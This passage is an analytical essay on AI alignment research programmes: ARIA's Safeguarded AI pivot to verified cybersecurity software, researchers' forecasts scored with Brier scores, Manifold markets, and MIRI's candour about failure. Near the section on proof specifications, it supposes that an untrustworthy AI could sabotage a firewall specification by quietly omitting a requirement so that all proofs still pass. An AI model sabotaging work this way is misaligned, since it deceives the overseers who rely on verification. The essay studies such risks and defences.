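Nine research teams were already working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

Applicants for the £18 million had to propose their own measures of success for four tasks: modelling the world, reasoning about the model, verifying safety and training controllers. They had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools did on each task, then forecast how the results would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI and assuming no slowdown. Suppose a team finds that off-the-shelf models can prove 20 percent of a set of safety properties, and expects general progress to raise this to 60 percent by the end of 2027. If the team forecasts 65 percent, it is promising to add only five percentage points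 through its own work.

None of the other agendas called for researchers to separate their own contribution from what would happen anyway. It was a good question, and Dalrymple's own answer soon led to the end of the award.

### How ARIA changed course

Applications were due on 1 October 2025. ARIA had warned in its April 2025 call, *Safeguarded AI*, that it might fund nobody, and it had paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select no teams. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple, who hadn't realised this was possible, quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

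Dalrymple gave this account in an interview ARIA published on 28 November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought a dedicated team would add much less, because many of the capabilities it was supposed to develop would "come online soon by default". ARIA moved the £18 million to the toolkit for models and proofs.

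Dalrymple was unusually frank in the interview about how informal the decision was, and stopping early was probably better than spending £18 million on work he no longer believed in. But his evidence doesn't settle the second of his three claims. METR's results showed that models were getting better at software tasks. They didn't show whether anyone can train a competitive controller with proved safety limits, and the programme ended this stage before testing that.

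In early 2026, ARIA also cancelled the second stage of applications, which would have funded work on physical systems such as energy networks. The existing projects could run to their planned end, and a few might get extensions. New work would focus on cybersecurity. The explanation is on the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced fast enough, ARIA wrote, to falsify "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use AI can serve harmful purposes as well as peaceful ones.)

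This hypothesis matters because the gatekeeper restrains only the AI that people choose to put behind it. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI to the public than a general-purpose chatbot, by keeping the most dangerous models isolated and giving customers narrow products with guarantees. If attackers can use powerful models directly, those guarantees would not protect against them.

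ARIA said plainly that one of its hypotheses was false, which few research programmes do. But the hypothesis wasn't among the three claims Dalrymple had listed for testing, so readers of the 2024 thesis couldn't have known how much depended on it. ARIA also didn't say which models had provided the evidence against it. Fast progress alone doesn't make developers release what they build.

Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, took over as director. In May 2026, Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis. She said the programme was changing because AI was progressing quickly and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient by helping people to verify the huge amounts of software that AI writes.

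### What happened to the 2026 dates

Nobody could meet the May 2026 milestone as written, because the organisation that was supposed to sign off the requirements never existed. Neither the programme page nor the new thesis reports whether the developers finished the requirements with somebody else's approval. The 2027 plan has a similar problem, since ARIA had expected the same organisation to maintain the finished software. Ammann lists the toolkit's long-term maintenance among her open questions.

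The July choice between application areas didn't take place either. ARIA had already made cybersecurity the main focus months earlier.

The September milestone still applied after the plan changed, because the theory teams kept their contracts and objectives. They were to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new language. On 24 September, ARIA's page still described the definition as the "intended output", although several of the theory projects had closed. The page may have been out of date, but there is no public sign that the theorists delivered the document on time.

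ARIA set new application dates in a £20 million funding call of 20 May, replacing the old ones (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). It planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams" to build and verify security software, and one independent "Red Team" to attack it. Applications were due on 1 July, and work was to start on 1 September and end in November 2027.

By October, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had planned. Their aims ranged from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. At the advertised £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, eight Blue Teams would use up the whole £20 million, leaving nothing for a Red Team. ARIA may have found more money, made smaller awards or counted the Red Team among the eight.

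A second round closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*. In early December, ARIA was still inviting Blue Teams to apply on its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*.

### Two sets of success criteria

| 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians can model real systems and specify safety | A toolkit with which fleets of AI agents can model and verify many more kinds of system | Harder, but vaguer |
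| A trained controller with proved safety limits that beats uncertified ones, at least in simulation | None | Dropped |
| An organisation uses a safeguarded AI system in critical physical operations | AI-assisted verification works on important systems, starting with cybersecurity | Not comparable, but probably easier |
| A demonstration area worth billions of pounds in total | Application areas worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year | About the same |
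| A consensus that guaranteed-safe AI is feasible in under 15 years, with over 5 percent of unconstrained AI's value | Evidence that changes what experts believe is achievable | Easier |

The two sums are equal before discounting for delay, since £200 million a year for 20 years is £4 billion. The yearly figure also appears in the 2024 thesis's description of suitable application areas.

The toolkit has become more ambitious. Dalrymple's version was for AI that controls physical systems, while Ammann's also covers software, computer chips and scientific models. She compares its most ambitious form to the theory behind modern databases, but sets no figure for how large a system the toolkit must handle or how quickly it must do so. She plans to keep "regularly recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier". This makes sense when AI is improving so quickly, but it leaves outsiders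 with no fixed target to check in 2027. She also expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends.

The programme's applications have changed the most. In 2024, its goal was to prove properties of an AI's behaviour while the AI runs part of the physical world. Dalrymple's first idea for the new direction was a verified firewall, which is ordinary software even if an AI wrote it. The firewall might keep out a rogue AI, but verifying it wouldn't show that any AI is safe.

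Engineers also already know that verified software can work. About a decade ago, HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, used it in vehicles including a manned helicopter, and it withstood determined attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive. The open question is how much labour verification requires. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI can greatly reduce that labour. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82 percent of tasks in one programming language but only 27 percent in another.

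In one respect, the new test is stricter. Blue Teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a system, one week of attacks by the Red Team and one week to review the results and choose the next target. ARIA also assesses how precise the specification is, how realistic the assumed threats are, and whether anyone is likely to adopt the system. The teams must publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can check them. The publication rule doesn't cover the Red Team's reports, which would be the best evidence of whether the systems resist attack.

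When the director changed, ARIA said that the "core mission" of building a mathematical assurance toolkit "remains the same". In 2024, however, the toolkit was only one of the programme's three parts, and the stated goal was to show that the whole gatekeeper process could work. Grading the programme on the toolkit alone would therefore mean using a narrower goal than the original.

In November 2026, work outside ARIA strongly supported the bet on cheaper verification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove important security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of computer-checked proof. These were the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

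ARIA is supposed to fund things that are unlikely to happen without it. Dalrymple dropped the machine-learning work because AI companies would soon provide much of it anyway, and after this result the same may be true of some verified security software. ARIA could reply that companies will choose the software that matters to them, and that somebody still has to protect water systems and power grids.

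### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that people commonly considered quantitative safety guarantees "either impossible or impracticable". Critics who call them impracticable think the work would take too long and offer too little compared with using the best models directly. Dalrymple intended his demonstrations to answer them, but ARIA has cancelled the second and replaced the third, so the critics have little reason yet to change their minds.

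The original application teams laid some groundwork. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with industrial partners. Building such a model is the first step towards a guarantee in the gatekeeper design.

The US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI, and said it supported a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Limits of this kind apply to methods that must settle every possible case, so they don't show that safety guarantees are impossible. Engineers can still design a particular controller so that they can prove things about it, and the gatekeeper can reject any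 controller that has no proof. Dalrymple's design also included continuous monitoring from the start, in case the world stops matching the model.

The possible mismatch between model and world is a more serious problem. If the grid engineers forget that a heatwave can bring down several power lines at once, their controller could have a valid proof and still cause a blackout. Kosoy made the same point with the example of the secure protocol and the birthday password. Besides monitoring, Dalrymple's answer was to have people audit the models and to choose areas that scientists already understand and can measure and predict, where the main difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts". This is a reasonable answer for a power grid, but it leaves out much of what worries alignment researchers. For example, nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how people respond to a persuasive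 AI.

ARIA argues that cybersecurity avoids much of this difficulty. An attacker on a network can only send bits to a machine, so engineers can in principle describe everything the machine might do in response. This argument covers only what ARIA calls "pure cyber", which excludes tricking employees, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers. ARIA cites an estimate that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs everywhere would leave at least 60 percent of the cost. ARIA replies that defenders could then concentrate on the rest. It also accepts that a specification may be incomplete or overlook a real line of attack, which is why it wants a Red Team.

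Specifications become a bigger concern as AI does more of the work. The 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of machine code that people have to take on trust. That is still a lot to check by hand. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, and part of the toolkit is meant to help people audit them.

She also asks whether the best models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", because how much AI can help people depends on how well aligned it is. A proof checker catches false proofs even if the AI that wrote them is untrustworthy. But an untrustworthy AI that helps write the specification for a firewall could deliberately leave a way in by omitting one requirement, and every proof would still pass.

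## Forecasts researchers made about their own agendas, and how to score them

ARIA's delivery dates were terms in its funding calls. When the other researchers gave a date or a probability, they were usually making a prediction, so readers can score them as forecasters.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020s | Kosoy | More likely than not, a pretty good theory of deep learning | Early 2030s | Open |
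| Dec 2021 | Wentworth | "Better than a 50/50 chance" that his plan works in time | Before AGI | Open, but he has since lowered his odds |
| Dec 2021 | Wentworth | The alignment field gets a roadmap and toolset in about 5 years | About now | Apparently missed |
| Dec 2021 | Wentworth | "Expect/hope" to have abstraction algorithms ready to demonstrate | Mid-2022 | Missed |
| Dec 2021 | Christiano, Cotra and Xu | Optimistic about "significant" progress on ELK | End of 2022 | Too vague to score |
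| Dec 2022 | Wentworth | The plan takes about 8 years, counted from 2021 | End of 2029 | Open |
| Dec 2022 | Wentworth | 40% that the field converges on decoding networks' internal language | End of 2024 | Missed |
| March 2023 | Turner | 65% that adding vectors can quickly change a language model's values | None | Came true, in his judgment |
| End of 2024 | Byrnes | Submits a neuroscience paper | Spring 2025 | Not in his review of 2025 |
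| By 2025 | Matolcsi | Roughly 0% for ARC's full plan (colleagues usually said 10 to 20%) | None | Open |
| 2026 | Christiano | "Less than 50-50" that explanations are tractable to find | None | Open |
| 2026 | Christiano | About 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals | Before broadly superhuman AI | Open |
| 2026 | Christiano | If ARC fails, a "significant probability" of finding out within 6 to 12 months | 2027 at the latest | Open |

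Wentworth's first forecast, in *The Plan*, gave better than even odds that his plan would work before AGI arrived, and his median guess for AGI's arrival was 10 to 15 years away. If AGI arrives in 2028, the plan has to work by then. If the plan fails in the way he had in mind, nobody will be left to score the forecast. The Bayesian Conspiracy's podcast episode *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023) mistook the AGI timeline for the plan's own, advertising better than even odds of aligning AI "in 10-15 years". Wentworth had also run the two together in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), where he described solving alignment "in the next 10-15 (well, now 9-14) years".

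He lowered his odds in *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), where he put the chance of a good outcome below 50 percent. A good outcome doesn't require his plan to work, since someone else might align AI. But if the plan working would lead to a good outcome, his odds for the plan must also have been below 50 percent.

In the same post, he estimated that he and Lorell needed to be three to four times as productive, which implies a forecast. A commenter on *The Plan 2025 Update* took this to mean he assumed AGI was about ten years away. If so, the work would have taken 30 to 40 years at their pace at the time.

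They may not have ten years. In 2024, Wentworth thought the excitement over OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, was probably overblown. If it was, he expected AI that could improve itself in about ten years and thought an AI winter (a slump in interest and funding) was likely within "the next year or so". If it wasn't, he expected such AI within two to three years. No winter came, which is evidence for the shorter estimate.

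Kosoy's forecast is mostly about other people's work, since she gives deep learning theory low priority. Around the same time, she said she had a concrete pathway to her own agenda's aim, a theory of rational agents, but she gave no date for reaching it.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If a forecaster gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to $N$ events, and $o_i$ is 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

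$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A 50 percent forecast of an event that doesn't happen scores $0.5^2 = 0.25$, and a 10 percent forecast scores $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If the event happens, the 10 percent forecast scores $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Someone who knows nothing about the questions can score 0.25 by answering "50 percent" to all of them, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 has done worse than an uninformed one could.

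Forecasters get the best expected score, where lower is better, by stating what they believe. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance. Someone who says 10 percent has an expected score of $0.1 \times 0.81 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.09$, while someone who says 50 percent scores 0.25. But someone who says 0 percent has an expected score of 0.10, which is barely worse than saying 10 percent. If ARC's full plan fails, Matolcsi will score 0, only slightly better than his former colleagues, who will score between 0.01 and 0.04. If it succeeds, he will score 1 and they will score between 0.64 and 0.81.

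Only two forecasts in the table have both a probability and a fairly clear outcome. Wentworth gave a 40 percent chance that the field would converge on the internal language of networks. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano sorted the large majority of current alignment research into three other categories and called ambitious work on the insides of networks the largest exception. Wentworth's forecast therefore seems to have failed, for a penalty of 0.16. Turner's forecast of 65 percent gets a penalty of 0.12, but five days earlier he had said 35 percent, which would have gotten 0.42. A fair score would weight each of his probabilities by how long he held it.

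The average of 0.16 and 0.12 is 0.14, which beats 0.25 but says almost nothing, since it combines one forecast each from two people.

Several of the other forecasts have no probability to score. Wentworth didn't say how confident he was that the field would have a roadmap and toolset by about now, but he called this "a crucial load-bearing part" of his model, so he can hardly have thought it unlikely. If he meant 60 percent, his Brier score for the miss is 0.36, and if he meant 90 percent, it is 0.81. He had allowed that he might have a workable paradigm that nobody else adopted, but at the end of 2025 he was still looking for his next foothold, so that version appears to have failed too. He usually publishes his review in December, so he may grade the forecast himself within weeks.

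### How little four misses can show

Suppose a researcher makes four forecasts of success and all four fail. If such forecasts come true half the time, the chance of four misses in a row is $0.5^4 = 0.0625$. If they come true a tenth of the time, it is $0.9^4 = 0.6561$. Four misses are therefore about 10 times as likely under the lower rate.

The right conclusion to draw from that depends on what the reader believed before. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now be 91 percent sure of the lower one, while someone who favoured the higher rate by 10 to 1 should now be roughly undecided.

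The misses are much less useful for distinguishing between two low rates. Four failures favour 10 percent over 20 percent by only 1.6 to 1, and it would take 20 failures in a row to reach 10 to 1. No foundational researcher will live to see the results of 20 agendas, so we will probably never learn from results alone whether ARC's staff should have said 10 or 20 percent.

These calculations also assume that the forecasts are independent. Wentworth missed his dates for the algorithms, for convergence and apparently for the roadmap, but the last two are nearly the same forecast. He expected the field to get its roadmap by converging on a shared problem, so missing the first date made him likely to miss the second. That makes his record closer to two misses than three. Most of the other forecasts aren't due yet.

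Christiano pointed out that if every similarly resourced safety project were as promising as ARC, some of the gambles would pay off. This is true if there are enough projects, but with six independent projects at 10 percent each, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47 percent. If all six failed, that would be only weak evidence that 10 percent had been too high.

### What traders expected

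Outsiders have bet on some of these agendas on Manifold, a site where people trade mostly with play money and a question's price serves as its probability. The idea for several of the markets came from a forum post, *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work*, which proposed that people write down questions such as how they would rank an agenda's importance in three years, commit to answering them, and open a market on each answer. A pseudonymous reader, tailcalled, promised to judge four of the agendas after four years.

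| Question | Odds | Traders | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety has achieved something important | 22% | 20 | 20 Oct 2026 |
| Shard theory has | 14% | 22 | 20 Oct 2026 |
| Natural abstractions has | 13% | 31 | 20 Oct 2026 |
| Infra-Bayesianism has | 10% | 22 | 20 Oct 2026 |
| ELK is still a major problem | 74% | 30 | 20 Oct 2026 |
| ARC's heuristic arguments have substantially advanced alignment | 26% | 5 | 1 Jan 2027 |

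The first four prices are from June 2026, and the last two are from undated snapshots.

If tailcalled answers no to all four agendas, the June prices will score 0.024, which is excellent. If exactly one agenda gets a yes, whichever it is, the prices will still beat 0.25, the score for giving every agenda a 50% chance. If any two get a yes, the prices will score worse than that. The traders' reputation could therefore depend on tailcalled's opinion of one agenda.

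That opinion may not be independent of the researchers either. In the rules for the natural abstractions market, tailcalled allows for consulting respected alignment researchers and names Wentworth and Byrnes as examples, so Wentworth could end up advising on his own grade. The market's test is also much easier than the one Wentworth set himself, because it requires only some important good result since the market opened. Natural latents came after that, so someone who finds them important could fairly answer yes. Even a good new research direction would count if it grew out of the programme.

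Some traders doubted that the price meant much. One complained that nobody seemed to respond to the money on offer, and was tempted to push the price to an extreme "just to see if anyone is even paying attention".

A no on Manifold's *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026* could mean either that ELK, ARC's first problem, had been solved or that it had been the wrong problem to work on. The market's creator would answer no if somebody had solved ELK in a practical way. In reply to a trader's question, the creator said the answer would also be no if ELK was unsolved but no longer seemed crucial to alignment, given strong enough evidence.

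The criteria are clearest in Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* The question would resolve yes if the research produced a broadly applicable method for detecting anomalies, or if Christiano publicly said it had substantially advanced alignment. Mathematics with no direct use in alignment would not count. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote instead that explaining the small *AlgZoo* networks would be "a huge milestone" that ARC had yet to reach. The question seems likely to resolve no, which would give the traders a scoring penalty of about 0.07.

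### Do Christiano's numbers fit together?

Christiano says ARC's success rests mainly on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The second is that explaining an interesting phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Developers find complex behaviours by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's weights during training, and ARC hopes to find the explanations the same way. He calls the second bet "much riskier" and gives it less than even odds.

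His 10 percent estimate covers more than winning both bets. ARC would also have to handle models trained on real-world data and use its explanations to answer questions that sampling can't, all before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the first bet has a 90 percent chance and the second has a 40 percent chance given the first, ARC has a 36 percent chance of winning both. It would then need about a 28 percent chance of achieving the rest to reach 10 percent overall, so the figures seem compatible.

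He also estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent", for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. This is a cut of 0.4 percentage points, or 2 percent of the original risk. If all of it came from the 10 percent of cases where ARC succeeds, the work would have to reduce the risk in those cases by a fraction $r$, where

$$0.10 \times r \times 20 = 0.4, \quad\text{so}\quad r = 0.2.$$

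In the successful cases, ARC's present work would have to cut the risk by a fifth, from 20 percent to 16. Christiano thinks success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that starting now makes success significantly more likely. For example, if success halved the risk and there were a 40 percent chance that it wouldn't have happened without the present work, that work would cut the risk by a fifth on average. He also counts some smaller ways for ARC to help, so the main one needs to contribute less than a fifth.

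The requirement is higher if ARC is useful only as a backup. Suppose existing alignment methods fail in 25 percent of cases, and half of those end in takeover. That accounts for 12.5 of the 20 percentage points of risk, and the rest comes from developers who use workable methods badly. If ARC helps only with the 12.5 points, it has to remove 4 of them when it succeeds, or about a third, which still fits "by a lot".

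Christiano's numbers are a better basis for scoring him than his words, which are less consistent. In the comments, he called it "fairly likely" that AI would take over even though existing methods could work in principle, because developers hadn't applied them well enough. A reader pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with an overall takeover risk of 20 to 30 percent. Christiano explained that he had only meant to deny that those cases were "just a cakewalk".

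Christiano's claim about recognising failure gives readers another check, because his odds of success should rise if a year passes without ARC discovering that it has failed. Suppose "significant probability" means 50 percent. Out of 100 possible futures, ARC succeeds in 10 and discovers its failure within a year in 45 of the other 90. After a year without that discovery, 55 futures remain, including the 10 successes, so the chance of success should have risen to about 18 percent. If "significant" means 30 percent, it should have risen to about 14 percent. If he still says 10 percent, readers can ask what bad news offset the increase.

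He also said how ARC might find out. ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. That rule covers individual methods, and he didn't say how many ARC would have to drop before it gave up on the agenda.

### Students, theses and theories

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects have run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to take 34 days and took 56. Fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. Even assuming everything went as badly as it could, they predicted an average of only 49 days.

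Wentworth knew about the planning fallacy and tried to correct for it. In 2021, he thought he could probably turn whatever he understood into a usable alignment method in under 12 months, but he allowed 18 to 24. His gut estimate for the whole plan was eight years, and he later said his public odds had included an allowance for the fallacy. The students' theses took about 1.6 times as long as they expected. Multiplying eight years by 1.6 gives about 13, which is within his range of 10 to 15 years, so his allowance would have been about right for a thesis.

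Wentworth had hoped to have his abstraction algorithms ready in about six months, but by the end of 2025 he had spent more than seven times as long without reporting that they were ready. A student writing a thesis knows roughly what a finished one looks like and that earlier students have finished theirs, so the main uncertainty is how long it will take. Nobody knows whether a general algorithm for extracting abstractions exists in the form Wentworth wanted, and multiplying the estimated time by 1.6 doesn't help if the work might never be finished.

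The study's findings about short, well-defined tasks carry over better. Wentworth set himself one such task in 2021, when he planned to re-evaluate his project after six months, and he published the review in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* roughly on schedule. A review is easier to schedule than a proof because its timing depends only on the researcher and not also on the mathematics.

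Buehler and colleagues found that people who connected their predictions to their own past experience were no longer biased towards optimism. Otherwise, they tended to explain earlier delays by unusual circumstances that wouldn't recur. Foundational researchers have few finished projects to learn from, and the nearest example for Wentworth was MIRI. In *The Plan*, he asked why he expected to go so much faster than MIRI had, and answered that MIRI had been asking "not-quite-the-right-questions". This resembles the excuses people gave for their own delays, though he argued that his own questions were easier because biology, economics and machine learning provide plenty of data about agents.

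Christiano relies on a much longer record, arguing that people have "eventually" explained surprising results of computations in mathematics and physics in essentially every case. That is decent evidence for his first bet, but "eventually" can mean centuries, and ARC has to succeed before AI overtakes its researchers.

The 1994 study also found that observers made the opposite mistake and overestimated how long other people would take. The low prices on Manifold could be too pessimistic for the same reason.

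## How candid the self-grades are

Too few forecasts have come due for anyone to judge these researchers by their scores, but readers can already judge how openly they reported what happened. This section applies the four questions for any self-grade to the six programmes.

| Programme | Criterion written first? | Graded on the original wording? | Failure defined? | Usable by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
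| Wentworth | Yes. He named his experiments and first milestone in 2021 | Partly. He graded the missed milestone but let some later steps drop | No. He set no threshold for his experiments | Partly. Anyone can try an image editor, but he judged overall progress by feel |
| Kosoy | Yes. She published her list in 2018 and again in 2023 | Partly. She annotated the 2023 list but didn't go through the 2018 one | No. She thought a failed theory would probably teach her something too | Yes, if they know the mathematics |
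| ARC | Yes. Both tests came before most of the work | Partly. It reported failed strategies but not whether it met its hopes for 2022 | Partly. One counterexample sinks a strategy, but ARC has no deadline for giving up the agenda | Partly. Only ARC can say what counts as "mechanistic" |
| Byrnes | Mostly. He posed his main question two years before he offered an answer | Yes. He called the answer a sketch with hazy details | Partly. An experiment could count against the sketch, but he set no test for his view of language models | Partly. Everyday behaviour is a rough check, and the rest needs brain data that nobody has |
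| Shard theory | Partly. Turner made some predictions early, but the team published its questions after its first experiments | Mostly. Turner graded his essay claim by claim, but the promised maze retrospective doesn't seem to exist | Only recently, in two predictions about reward | Only for those two predictions |
| Safeguarded AI | Yes. The 2024 thesis listed three claims to refute | No. ARIA cancelled or replaced two of the three demonstrations before they were due | Partly. Dalrymple said little about what he would conclude from a failure | Mostly. Anyone can see whether an organisation uses a system, but the new toolkit goal has no figures |

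No programme clearly defines what would count as failure. Byrnes and Turner have admitted the most errors, but outsiders can apply Kosoy's criteria more easily than theirs. Researchers can admit every mistake they notice without having set a test that might reveal the ones they missed.

### A verdict nobody else could check

The bluntest self-grade in the field came from MIRI. In 2017, it began a project to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. In December 2019, it reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed".

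He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. They thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether to blame how they had done the research, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the theory behind it. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work. Soares still had some hope for the theory. Nine days later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put it more gently, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected".

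MIRI's verdict does badly on the four questions. MIRI had described the 2017 research mainly as things it was looking for, without saying what would count as finding them. Soares judged failure by his own loss of hope. MIRI also kept most of the research secret, so outsiders couldn't check the verdict or work out which of the three explanations was right. The verdict didn't cover MIRI's public theoretical work, and MIRI named infra-Bayesianism as one of the two most interesting public results of that year.

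MIRI (2024) explained in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* why it had made a larger change and now put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It wrote that there had been little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Politicians and the public had also taken the risk more seriously than expected, which made an international agreement to halt the most dangerous development seem more possible. MIRI still thought its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to work.

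A MIRI staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. A reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. This is a good objection because MIRI had strong evidence that its own project was failing, but that failure, for reasons its leaders couldn't identify, is much weaker evidence about whether other people will succeed.

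### Donors, recruits and readers who remember

Researchers often write progress reports for people they hope will fund or join them. MIRI reviewed its target of hiring about ten researchers in a 2019 fundraising post that also showed a running total of donations. When it announced the failure a year later, it had already received more than $6 million in 2020 and wasn't holding a formal fundraiser that winter. Failure is easier to admit when an organization isn't asking for donations, but MIRI had also had another disappointing year by then, so the timing doesn't show that the need for money softened the 2019 report.

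Kosoy addressed both her track record and the possibility of failure in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an application for money to hire a third researcher. She summed up her record with Appel as "much relevant research over the years". Asked how the project might fail, she said that the chosen direction might turn out "largely unsuccessful", but did not say how she would know. The application raised no money. Her group had spent about $400,000 in the past year, with ARIA and MIRI among its funders. In a field this small, the people best able to assess an agenda may also be funding it.

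In her later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that she had more problems ready than competent researchers to work on them. That may well be true, but it also helps her recruit researchers and lets her explain slow progress without faulting the theory. In its half-yearly update, the Israeli organisation ALTER (2025) described her work only as making "additional progress", which readers can't compare with any goal.

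Researchers also have strong reasons to be honest. One who exaggerates to donors may come to believe the exaggeration and waste years of their life. Expert readers also remember what researchers have written. In 2022, a reader of *The Plan* thanked Wentworth for warning about theory running ahead of practice. Two years later, another reader quoted the warning to him and asked whether the gap had grown. He replied that crossing the gap had been about as hard as he expected.

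Readers also reward candour. One commenter on MIRI's 2024 announcement admired the "impressive epistemic humility" it must have taken to change course. A reader of Wentworth's six-month review of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* praised him for reporting as promised, but added that most people needn't read the review. Such praise makes bad news easier to publish, though writers can earn some of it just by sounding humble.

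Since 2020, MIRI has begun arguing for a halt to AI development, partly because it believes alignment research won't succeed in time. This gives it a new incentive to grade that research harshly. One commenter worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research then appeared to make progress. Another replied that if MIRI was wrong about this, people should trust it less on other subjects.

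### The reviews that nobody writes

Suppose ten researchers each start an agenda, and after three years, three of the agendas are going well. Those three researchers publish yearly reviews, and so do two of the other seven. The remaining five have moved on to different work and publish no reviews. A reader finds five reviews, three of them positive, and concludes that 60 percent of agendas are going well. The true figure is 30 percent, even though every review is honest.

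Medical researchers have measured a similar effect. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98 percent of antidepressant trials with positive results get published, compared with 48 percent of those with negative results. At those rates, if half of all trials had positive results, about 67 percent of published trials would have them.

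Nobody has counted the missing reviews in alignment research, but there are signs of the same problem. Turner had largely stopped developing shard theory before he explained why. MIRI quoted Soares's verdict again in 2024 without saying which of his three explanations had turned out to be right. Matolcsi, who wrote his criticisms after leaving ARC, is an exception. The six programmes in the table are also a biased sample, because the table couldn't include a programme that set goals and then went quiet.

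Some groups still report on their work but choose not to grade it. In *What Rethink Priorities General Longtermism Team Did in 2022*, Zhang called public self-evaluations often helpful but prone to bias, and decided to describe the team's work instead. This avoids a biased grade, but leaves the grading to readers, who know less about the work than the team does.

### How experts explain a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts for almost 20 years and published his findings in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Each question had three possible outcomes. According to Collins, the experts barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance.

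In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes how the less accurate experts defended themselves. They often said that a forecast had nearly come true, but almost none of them made the same allowance for people who had predicted the opposite. Some said they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. Others started as confident forecasters and ended up doubting that anyone could forecast at all. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

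Some of this appears in the alignment record:

- **"I was nearly right."** The clearest example is Wentworth's report in 2021 that he was very close to his first milestone.
- **"It was the right mistake."** This is rare. Wentworth could easily have called his image editor a gamble worth taking, but he called it a mistake. Byrnes's diplomatic answer about language models sounds similar, but he gave it before knowing the outcome, so it is a reason for a bet and not an excuse for losing one.
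- **"Nobody can forecast this."** None of the six has retreated this far. Wentworth came closest, with his "median" plan in the 2023 version of *The Plan*. Christiano went the other way and published more numbers.
- **Misremembered confidence.** Turner's later account of his forecast about steering language models left out the days when he had doubted it, though his old figures are still public.

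ARIA and MIRI gave another explanation, that AI had advanced faster than they expected. This is true and a good reason to change a plan, but it is also convenient, because nobody has to ask whether the original research was going well.

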